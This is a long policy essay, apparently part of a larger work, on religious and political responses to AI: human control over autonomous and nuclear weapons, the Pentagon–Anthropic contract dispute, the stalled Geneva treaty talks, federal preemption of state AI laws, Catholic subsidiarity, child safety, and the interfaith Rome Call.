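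Others argue from mercy that people should decide. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because he was "visibly a fellow-creature". The man was a lawful target, so a perfectly accurate machine would have shot him. But mercy alone doesn't show that people should decide, because soldiers who can show mercy can also commit massacres. A machine that kept to its rules would not have taken part in the killings at My Lai.

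The religious statements rely mostly on a view of what killing requires. On this view, a person who kills has to recognise the victim's life as a reason not to, and then judge that something outweighs it. A machine that only classifies sensor readings treats a man as it would treat a truck. This argument would weaken if machines came to understand what they were doing. A believer could still cite the evangelical principles of 2019, which hold that God will judge only human beings for what their tools do, but that would not persuade a general who does not believe in God.

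Following the religious rule may lead to far fewer than eight extra deaths, though, because an army can require the soldier and the machine to agree before anyone fires. If their mistakes were independent, both would misjudge only 0.2 civilians in 100, a tenth of the machine's own rate. The rule doesn't forbid a machine to prevent a killing. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since a farmer carrying a pipe might fool both, and soldiers who trust a machine tend to stop checking it. More enemy fighters would also escape. Still, human approval needn't make strikes less accurate, and its main drawback is the time it takes.

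### Twenty signers write to Congress

On 17 April 2026, 20 people wrote to the chairs and ranking members of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees: Roger Wicker, Jack Reed, Mike Rogers and Adam Smith. In the opening of the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they write on behalf of "shepherds of our communities". Six signers are rabbis, including Jack Shlachter of the Los Alamos Jewish Center, in the town where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. Two come from the Buddhism & AI Initiative, two teach at Notre Dame, and Monsignor Stuart Swetland is at Donnelly College, a Catholic college in Kansas. Others include Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute, the economist Glen Weyl and the heads of Mormon Women for Ethical Government. No signer heads a large denomination, and none of the organisations listed is Muslim.

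The signers use both arguments without separating them. They write that today's AI "is not ready" to make life-or-death decisions, which suggests that a later model might be. They also write that people must "never" delegate the decision to a machine. A senator who accepted only the first argument could vote for a ban now and vote to repeal it after a few good test results.

Their more precise request is for a law requiring a person to examine each target that an AI recommends, confirm that striking it complies with the rules of war, and then explicitly authorise the strike. They would allow exceptions for emergencies and for systems such as missile defence, where delay is dangerous.

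The signers say that no American law currently requires this. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The signers object that the phrase is vague, that the policy contains waivers and that the Secretary of Defense can change it without asking Congress. The wording also leaves the department to decide both what is appropriate and whether it has complied, though an official could defend it by arguing that shooting down a missile needs less deliberation than bombing a house.

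Later events supported the signers' complaint. Seven weeks after they wrote, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and civilians under a hurried revision. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the order calls for "rigorous oversight" but doesn't specify who would carry it out.

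In *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco cites a poll in which 75 per cent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. The alternative in the question was leaving them "entirely to AI systems", so a person who would let one operator supervise fifty armed drones could also have agreed. The poll is therefore stronger evidence of support for the principle of human judgment than for the signers' rule.

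### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The "recent controversy" that the signers mention began with a contract. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the Pentagon would not let a private contractor set limits on it and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred it from government contracts.

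Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label, finding that the Pentagon had probably violated the company's rights to due process and free speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that Anthropic won again in August but was still fighting a separate designation under a different statute. The separate designation may be why a Pentagon official insisted in September that the company remained a supply chain risk, as Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported.

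Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons differs from the religious one because it rests on the risk of error, and would no longer apply once models became reliable enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, but that the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

The religious signers write that elected representatives should decide when a machine may kill, not a defence contractor, a technology executive or a cabinet secretary acting alone. They thus accept the Pentagon's best argument, that a company shouldn't have a veto over national defence, but not that the Pentagon should therefore decide for itself. Until Congress acts, a supplier's contract may be one of the few outside limits on the Pentagon, and the government is making such limits harder to keep. Under Trump's June order, officials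 must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, according to an outline in Small Wars Journal (2026).

Congress has moved part of the way. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill based largely on a proposal by Reed, one of the four people the signers had addressed, and Senator Chris Coons. Liang reports that the bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and that the military keep records of how it selected targets. But the committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. Under its draft, a strike could go ahead because the operator did nothing, which gives him less responsibility than if he had to approve it. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang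 thought the Senate text faced an uncertain path.

### Leo's three criteria, and just war

In paragraph 197 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (reproduced by CCJR, 2026), Pope Leo XIV also warns that weapons which are easy to deploy make war more "feasible", although force should be a last resort in self-defence. This objection applies even if the weapons make no errors and a human pulls the trigger. A government that can attack without risking its own soldiers has one less reason to keep negotiating. Greater accuracy would make this worse, since voters tolerate a war more easily if few people on their own side die and the strikes seem clean.

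Paragraph 200 contains three criteria, which USCCB, the American bishops' conference, summarises:

- A human being must always be accountable, with a clear chain of responsibility.
- Nobody may delegate lethal force to automated processes, and it must stay under self-aware, responsible human control.
- Countries must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

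A country could meet the first requirement by naming a commander for every weapon, but it would still violate the second if the commander never saw the targets. In the full wording quoted by Human Rights Watch, Leo rules out "opaque or automated processes", and the ban on opaque processes may be the harder one to meet. An officer who approves a target because the software gave it a high score, without being able to find out why, has left the decision to an opaque process. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system recommended in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed the account.

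CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* supports Leo's point from a military perspective. It argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover it. A law that regulated only drones would miss the software, where most of the decisions are made.

Many Catholics paid more attention to paragraph 192, where Leo calls just war theory "outdated". The theory, developed by Augustine and Aquinas, sets conditions for going to war and for fighting it. Leo says people have too often used it to justify any kind of war, but he keeps the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". According to America Magazine (2026), he later told journalists that the theory came from centuries when nobody could imagine modern weapons. Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson had both invoked it in response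 to the pope's earlier remarks on war.

Pope Leo's remark that just war theory is outdated is less of a break with Catholic teaching than it sounds. In USCCB's *What Pope Leo thinks about 'just war' theory*, the theologian Anna Rowlands called the encyclical a significant development in Catholic thinking on war. But National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* notes that the Second Vatican Council had already distinguished defending a people from trying to subjugate others. Leo also still uses parts of the theory, including its conditions that war be a last resort and that civilians be protected. He seems to reject the theory as a way to justify war while keeping its limits. That position is coherent, but it leaves a Catholic officer judging a particular strike with little guidance except the tradition the pope called outdated.

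### AI and nuclear weapons

The Rome Declaration of July 2026, which Nobel laureates and others signed, applies the rule to nuclear war. Religion Watch counted about 200 participants, including 30 laureates and around 20 leading AI researchers. The declaration warns that AI in nuclear systems could leave less time for human judgment in a crisis or replace it, and that AI-driven information warfare could destroy the shared facts that trust and verification depend on. Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the pope's vicar for Rome, said that no machine or algorithm belongs at the centre of decisions about humanity's survival.

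The argument from error is strongest for nuclear weapons, because no one can correct the mistake afterwards and there are no past nuclear wars to test a system on. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. He was right, since the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

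Petrov's case also shows why it isn't enough for a person to make the final decision. A president who has ten minutes and a confident AI assessment may simply accept it. The Senate committee's draft would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but Liang notes that it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Addressing the Rome participants' concern about judgment in a crisis would require limits on AI's role in the warnings and advice that reach a leader, as well as in the launch order.

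Governments disagree about how to handle military AI. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution in 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia opposed it. Arms Control Association (2026) reported that many participants at a discussion in Geneva in 2026 said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that the meeting reached no consensus on what to do about military AI.

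Human control over nuclear launches is an awkward thing for many believers to ask for. Pope Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons, so a Catholic can't think a launch acceptable because a president knowingly ordered it. Letman (2026), in *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge*, reports that religious groups have responded to AI by redoubling their calls for nuclear disarmament. He also describes how badly disarmament is going. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and spending on nuclear weapons rose by nearly 20 per cent in a year. Keeping AI out of the launch decision is a much smaller request, because a government can grant it without giving up any warheads.

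### What if the enemy's weapons are faster?

The main military objection is that an enemy who lets machines decide will fire first. A person may need thirty seconds to approve a target, while a machine needs a fraction of a second. American planners take this seriously. *五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), an article by the Russian state agency Sputnik relaying Western press reports, says that revised American targeting doctrine still has humans initiate attacks for now, but adds that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems.

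Speed matters most when the target is another machine. A ship's crew has no time to discuss each incoming missile, and navies have used guns that fire at missiles automatically since the 1980s. The 20 signers accept this use, and their exception barely weakens the principle because destroying a missile kills nobody. But automatic defenses can still hit the wrong target. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, running largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen.

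When the target is a person, armies often have more time than the objection implies. Officers usually choose a building or a commander hours or days before a strike. A government that wanted autonomous weapons for such attacks would need a reason other than the enemy's speed, such as reducing staff.

Jamming is a more serious problem for the religious position. In Ukraine, both armies block the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that has lost its link must either break off the attack or finish it without a pilot, and a country whose drones break off may lose the battle. An officer could authorise the attack in advance, limited to armoured vehicles inside a small area for the next ten minutes. He would then have made a real decision, but the signers demand a decision about each target. If no civilians are near, this is arguably closer to firing artillery than to letting a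 machine decide whom to kill, but not in a town, where people can walk into the area after he has given the order.

A believer can also answer that an enemy's misconduct doesn't justify one's own. An army that shoots its prisoners moves faster than one that has to guard and feed them, but that doesn't entitle anyone else to shoot theirs. This reply is only as strong as the argument from conscience. A general who objects to autonomous weapons only because they make errors will drop the objection when losing the war seems worse than those errors.

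If both sides automate, neither keeps the advantage for long, and two fast systems could escalate a border incident before any human understood it. As with the wider AI race, the two countries might both prefer a limit that neither would adopt alone, so they would need a treaty.

### The Geneva talks

In August 2026 António Guterres of the UN and Mirjana Spoljaric of the Red Cross warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. They asked governments to use a conference in Geneva that November to begin negotiating a binding treaty. In his October address to AI scientists, Leo also asked the states meeting in Geneva for "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons", according to Silverman.

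The conference reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did not agree to start treaty talks on autonomous weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate".

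On 21 November the delegates agreed instead that experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called the agreement a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year".

Russia's position was no surprise. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who told the UN in 2023 that many delegations put human control first but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". The pope can't do much about a government that openly rejects his premise. *Pope Leo XIV urges end to arms race* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that four days after the conference ended, Leo appealed to world powers to stop the arms race and warned about digital warfare.

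The states that want a ban could write one without the states that don't. States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and the Vatican, which can join treaties as a state does, was in the small group that led the cluster bomb talks. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, although the treaties made the weapons less respectable. But in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. They said they could no longer go without a weapon that Russia was using.

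## Who should write the rules inside a country

Governments that can't agree on a treaty still have to decide what to do about AI at home. In the United States, this has become a dispute over whether the federal government or the states should decide. A federal law or rule can override state AI laws, which is called preemption. Congress has this power because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law.

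The AI race is one of the main arguments for preemption. In November 2025 President Trump called for one federal standard instead of 50 state standards, and warned that China would otherwise catch up easily. A start-up with six employees can't study 50 sets of rules. Even a large company will usually build one product for the whole country, so the strictest state may set the rules for everyone. Compliance also takes engineers' time away from improving models.

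How much this slows the country depends on what the laws require. Rules that differ without conflicting are often easy to reconcile. California normally gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a serious safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a developer that meets New York's deadline meets both. Contradictory rules would be worse. If one state made chatbot companies check identity documents and another forbade them to collect any, no single product could be legal in both.

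Many state AI laws have nothing to do with building models. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* warned that preemption would override state bans on using AI to make pornographic deepfakes, including of children. Repealing those bans wouldn't speed up the development of American models.

### Two letters from one coalition

Congress first considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the spring of 2025, as part of a budget bill. On 23 June a group of religious leaders called the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025) wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it. They objected especially to a plan to withhold federal broadband money from states that kept regulating AI, and called the plan coercion. A week later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

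Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were promoting the idea again in the autumn, and that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had shown interest in adding it to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members who dislike one clause find it hard to vote against the whole.

On 24 November 2025 the Word & Wisdom coalition (2025) sent Congress a second letter. The coalition's name translates the Greek in the first group's name. All the first group's members signed again except the imam Abdullah Antepli of Duke University, and much of the text is the same. MacKenzie counted 43 faith leaders backing the new version in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*. MacKenzie's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, publicised the letter, but the coalition led the effort.

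The list includes people who rarely sign anything together. Mat Staver, who founded the conservative Christian legal group Liberty Counsel, signed, as did Rabbi Melanie Aron for the Jewish Earth Alliance. Nineteen of the signers are rabbis. Others include Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), the Catholic ethicist Brian Patrick Green, Alex Sarkissian of the Buddhism & AI Initiative, and the heads of Mormon Women for Ethical Government.

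Their main reason is that "those closest to a community are often best positioned to discern its needs". They add that states have long tried out policies that the country later adopted, and that blocking state laws would silence churches and local lawmakers while leaving large technology companies to decide. They also object to putting the measure in a bill that Congress has to pass.

The signers argue that anyone who values American leadership in technology should resist concentrating power in a few hands. They don't oppose the race between nations, and they want neither to halt progress nor to "unleash chaos". They support a strong federal framework, as long as it strengthens the states' ability to act instead of replacing it.

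### The three-to-one poll

The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, published while Congress was considering the defence bill, found that 57 per cent of voters opposed adding preemption to it, 19 per cent were in favour and 24 per cent were unsure. Among Trump voters, 43 per cent were opposed, 25 per cent were in favour and nearly a third had no view. The institute's summary reports "majorities across parties", but opposition among Trump voters fell short of a majority.

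The institute also campaigns against preemption, and Michael Toscano, who directs its technology work, signed the November letter. The institute asked voters about adding a provision "to a military spending bill" that would block state regulation, so a voter could have objected only to where Scalise wanted to put it. The question didn't mention China or the cost of 50 sets of rules. Still, the institute's June poll on the earlier moratorium found almost the same result, 55 per cent to 18.

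A survey by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI*, found that 73 per cent of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Members of Congress who want a strong national law could cite this result as easily as the faith leaders could.

### Preemption without a statute

Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, so Trump sought much of the same result through Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order had the attorney general set up a task force solely to contest state AI laws in court. States whose AI rules counted as "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The religious coalition had called a similar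 threat coercion in June.

Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An order can't do so by itself, but it can send federal lawyers to court, where a judge has to find that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The administration's next moves couldn't eliminate state laws by themselves either. In March 2026 the White House published a framework recommending that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that existing federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

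Pressure can still change a law before a judge rules. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, with no ruling yet, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Butler's group complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. Polis had been uneasy about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits probably weren't the only reason for the change.

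In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would also put existing federal AI programmes into law. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

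The FRONTIER Act, from the same two members, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set terms for their own purchases. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so her version has a better chance there than the June draft had. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law.

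### Subsidiarity, with companies at the top

The faith leaders' main reason resembles subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to take them well. In its classic statement, from 1931, Pius XI wrote that it is wrong for a larger body to take over what a smaller one can do for itself. American Catholics have often cited the principle against the federal government. It would clearly favour Colorado over the federal government if it meant only that smaller governments are better.

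Pope Leo XIV applies subsidiarity differently in *Magnifica Humanitas*. In the digital world, he writes in paragraph 71, "the highest level is not the State" but the large companies that control data, expertise and the conditions of everyday life. If a company changes how its chatbot talks to twelve-year-olds, the change affects families in every state at once, and none of them can vote against it. Subsidiarity requires such companies to accept independent checks, explain their algorithms and give people a way to appeal.

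In Leo's terms, a law that blocks state rules without replacing them with federal ones gives the decision to the companies, though it looks like a transfer of power from the states to Washington. The companies then count as the overreaching authority. This is a strong argument against the ten-year moratorium, and an American can accept it without being Catholic, since it only requires agreeing that a company can govern people's lives.

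It is less helpful for choosing between state and federal law. In paragraph 72 Leo calls on "States and transnational institutions" to ensure fair rules, but by States he means countries, so the line doesn't support state laws such as Colorado's. In paragraph 69 he also says that subsidiarity doesn't excuse the State from acting, because smaller bodies often need public help to do their own work.

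Subsidiarity therefore supports state, federal and international rules for different problems, depending on who can handle each one well. A school district can decide whether ten-year-olds use a chatbot in class. A state can punish someone who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate. Few states could employ the specialists needed to audit the most powerful models, and an accident at a laboratory in California could hurt people in Ohio, so the federal government is better suited to that job. Only national governments could agree with China to slow down, and in paragraph 64 Leo asks for more effective international institutions.

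Supporters of preemption can use the principle too. Several leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, so its legislators can in effect set rules for Ohioans, who have no vote there. That is a good reason for Congress to write rules about AI development, but not to remove California's rules first, because the companies would then decide for Ohioans until Congress acted.

States can also use their freedom selfishly. Leo warns in paragraph 73 that subsidiarity without solidarity (concern for everyone's good) merely protects particular interests. If a governor offered AI companies weak safety laws in return for jobs, people elsewhere would bear some of the risk.

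### Could one federal law protect people better?

The faith leaders praise the states for leading the way, but early in the twentieth century some states with cotton mills were slow to ban child labour, partly because the mills could move to a state that allowed it. Congress passed a national ban in 1916, the Supreme Court struck it down two years later, and a lasting ban came only in 1938. In the 1960s many churches and synagogues asked the federal government to override state laws on segregation. A rabbi or minister who says that communities know their own needs best has to explain why it was right to override those laws.

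In September 2026, 23 states asked Congress to regulate AI because of risks to national security and infrastructure, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). A federal auditor with access to every leading laboratory would protect the people of Wyoming better than anything Wyoming could afford. It would be worth having even if it meant giving up a few state laws that nobody enforces.

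The 1938 law suggests a way to avoid this problem, because it set a minimum and left states free to be stricter. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Institute for Family Studies and other groups wrote to the Senate asking for the same approach to AI, with binding federal standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Their proposal is close to the federal framework that the religious coalition wanted, but it focuses more on catastrophic risk.

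A floor also has drawbacks. Companies would still face different rules in every state that went above it, so it would do little for people who think the country is losing the race because of 50 sets of rules. Judges would also have to decide which laws protect people more, even when two protections conflict. For example, federal law might require chatbot companies to keep teenagers' conversations private, while a state required them to tell parents when a child mentioned suicide.

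A temporary freeze on state laws could be a reasonable bargain if the federal protections started first. If the freeze starts first, companies benefit immediately while the public waits for Congress and the agencies to finish. Congress doesn't always do so: in 2024 the Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it.

### What the Catholic bishops want from Congress

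The US Conference of Catholic Bishops wrote to Congress about AI on 9 June 2025, two weeks before the first coalition letter. They began from the principle that technological development must centre on human dignity. Since the encyclical, the conference has published ten steps for keeping AI at humanity's service, which quote the letter and the pope. The table groups most of them by policy area. The bishops don't assign the steps to a level of government, so the last column applies the test of subsidiarity to each.

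| Area | What the bishops ask for | Who is best placed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Protection for them and other vulnerable people | States and Congress |
| Work | Respect for the dignity of work | States and Congress, which both make labour law |
| Decisions about people | Human beings who remain responsible | States for schools and most insurance, Congress for the armed forces |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data and freedom | States and Congress |
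| Environment | Responsible care for creation | Local and state governments, which approve most building |
| Public debate | Defence of truth | Mostly publishers and schools, because the First Amendment limits every government |
| Companies | Transparency and accountability | Congress, or a state where many developers work |
| Other countries | Cooperation based on solidarity | The federal government |

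A law that blocked all state action on AI would hinder most of this list, while a federal minimum standard that states could exceed would hinder very little of it.

The bishops became more active after the encyclical. On 16 September 2026 the committee that acts as their conference's board met technology companies and set up a Task Force on Preserving Human Dignity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. According to USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), more than a dozen bishops then went to Capitol Hill to ask for "meaningful safety guardrails" and laws to protect children online. The announcement took no position on whether federal rules should replace state ones, a question members of Congress would have had to settle before voting on any of the year's main bills.

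Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese covers much of Silicon Valley, chairs the US Catholic bishops' task force on AI. In November he told bishops that the task force would help lobby lawmakers, monitor AI's effects on jobs and share good practice with schools and parishes. Crux's *US Catholic bishops’ new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026) quotes him admitting that bishops "don't know much" about technology but are learning quickly. The task force has three academic consultants, including the moral theologian Charles Camosy, whose main interest is keeping human beings at the centre of health care. This also matters to the Church as an employer, since Catholic hospitals treat more than one in seven American patients each day.

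At the same meeting the bishops changed their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions also use. The conference will not invest in companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity. It can apply this rule without waiting for any government, but someone will have to decide which companies break it. The bishops could make the rule clearer by starting with a harm that is easy to recognise, such as a chatbot that has sexual conversations with children.

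### Why child safety brings them together

The NAE's position on children and AI appears mainly in the two coalition letters. Both list safeguarding children from "predatory digital environments" as the first thing a federal framework should do, followed by protecting people from AI-generated sexual images of themselves. Neither letter names chatbots, though a chatbot that encouraged a lonely teenager to depend on it would fit the description. Kim signed both as the association's president. One other signer noted that his organisation's name was for identification only, but Kim didn't, and the NAE posted the June letter on its website. These facts are better evidence of the association's support than a signature alone, though they don't show that its members or board voted on the letters.

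Child safety appeals to people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy because they can support it without predicting how AI will develop. A minister who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can be as angry about an app that undresses photographs of schoolgirls as one who expects superintelligence in five years. Most conservatives who dislike regulation already accept age limits on alcohol and pornography, so they don't need a new principle to support protecting children from AI. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, reported voters' demand for AI regulation as straightforward family news in *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026).

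Protecting children from AI also has little effect on the race between nations. Someone who told Trump that America must win can support strict rules for companion chatbots, because a company can keep children off a product without slowing its research. Those who want to prohibit superintelligence can support the rules too, since they also want to protect children. China also has rules to protect children from AI, so similar American rules would give it almost no advantage.

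Some of the polling exaggerates the conflict between protecting children and supporting the AI industry. In *Utah Poll Voters in the Beehive State Want AI Safeguards*, Toscano and Bailey write that Americans put protecting children ahead of AI industry growth by nine to one, and they accuse the administration of pursuing deregulation at children's expense. The figure comes from a September 2025 poll that made voters choose between safer chatbots for children and laws to "advance and subsidize the AI industry, such as preemption". Few people would choose industry subsidies over children's safety, but Congress could do both. It would then have to settle harder questions, because a company has to find out which users are children before it can treat them differently. That can mean checking everybody's age and collecting the personal data that the bishops want to protect.

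Supporters of preemption have noticed how strong an issue child safety is. Trump's December 2025 order told officials drafting a bill for Congress not to propose overriding state child safety laws, though it did not similarly protect those laws from the litigation task force. The FRONTIER Act would also leave protections for minors in place. These exemptions give the religious coalition part of what it wanted, but they could also divide it. A signer who joined mainly out of concern about chatbots and children might accept a bill that spared those laws, while one who cared about workers or uncontrollable models would still have reason to oppose it.

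## Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Sikh, Buddhist and Orthodox positions

Most of the religious argument over whether a country should race to build AI has come from American evangelicals and the Vatican. Leaders of other traditions seldom mention the contest between the United States and China when they write about AI. Several of them hold posts under governments that hope to become AI powers, so it is hard to know the reason for their silence.

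Leaders from many of these traditions have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which started as a Catholic project with two American technology companies.

### The Rome Call's six principles

On 28 February 2020, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia of the Pontifical Academy for Life signed the Rome Call with executives from Microsoft and IBM, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's minister of innovation. The Rome Call's authority comes from its signatories. According to AI and Faith, it is not an official document of the academy, although Church leaders led the work and submitted the text to the Vatican's Secretary of State for approval.

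Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) gives the full text, with these principles:

1. Transparency: people must be able to understand AI systems.
2. Inclusion: everyone should benefit, and systems must not discriminate.
3. Responsibility: somebody must always answer for what a machine does.
4. Impartiality: systems must not follow or create biases.
5. Reliability: systems must work reliably.
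6. Security and privacy: systems must be secure and respect their users' privacy.

The document singles out facial recognition as a risky technology and proposes a "duty of explanation". For example, if a bank's software refused someone a loan, the bank would have to tell the applicant how the software reached its decision, and someone at the bank would be accountable for it.

The Rome Call was completed almost three years before ChatGPT came out, and it contains nothing about AGI, superintelligence or competition between countries. Its fifth principle, reliability, could be stretched to cover superintelligence, since a machine that nobody can control isn't reliable, but each signatory judges its own reliability. Microsoft, a signatory, set up a team to work towards superintelligence in November 2025, and nothing in the Call prohibited this. The Call expresses the hope that AI will help to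 "build and maintain international peace", and it asks politicians, UN agencies and researchers to seek agreement on principles. It doesn't discuss what a government should do if a rival refuses to join.

Rome Call's *The call* commits signatories to comply with its principles but does not assign anyone to check that they do. Fortune (2020) predicted that critics would find it vague and hard to enforce, and noted that Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed. Cisco and Qualcomm have since joined.

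### From Rome to Hiroshima

Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz came from the council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah represented the president of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who sent a video message. Rome Call's *AI Ethics* (2023) quotes Weisz's warning that human creativity without moral guidance from God poses "an existential danger". Bin Bayyah said that Islam encourages people to seek knowledge, and that innovators must respect human dignity and protect life. A government could agree with both men and still race other nations to develop advanced AI. Pope Francis was more specific, and told the signers that nobody should let an algorithm decide an asylum seeker's fate.

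The largest signing of the Rome Call followed in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports eleven religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants. It describes the Call as "representative of most people on the planet" because 85 per cent of the world's people identify with a religion and leaders from all the major ones have signed.

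The signing in Japan shows that people from very different traditions could accept the six principles, which is easier when the principles leave out the most disputed questions. Sixteen people signed, and few of them lead an institution that could commit a whole religion, so a Hindu leader's signature, for example, does not mean that Hindus in general agreed.

Two further texts came out of the Hiroshima meeting. One of them, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, which Paolo Benanti presented, applies the six principles to generative AI. For example, people should be able to recognise machine-made images and text immediately and trace where they came from. Like the Call, the Addendum does not address rivalry between states.

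The second text, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal* (2024), comes closer. It warned that drones were already attacking without human judgment and that governments might leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI. It called for abolishing nuclear weapons and for a commitment never to use AI to destroy life, based on the Golden Rule in its negative form: don't do to others what you don't want done to yourself.

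Applied to the AI race, the rule would require an American official who dreads living under Chinese AI dominance to give up seeking American dominance over China. The organisers didn't draw this conclusion and addressed only weapons and war.

The interfaith movement has kept that focus. Religions for Peace, the international network to which the Japanese hosts belong, set out four objectives on AI before a council meeting in June 2026. Its *Marrying Wisdom to Action* (2026) lists among them a shared multifaith position on AI-enabled weapons and influence over how governments control such weapons. None of the four objectives concerns superintelligence.

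### Judaism: many rabbis and no pope

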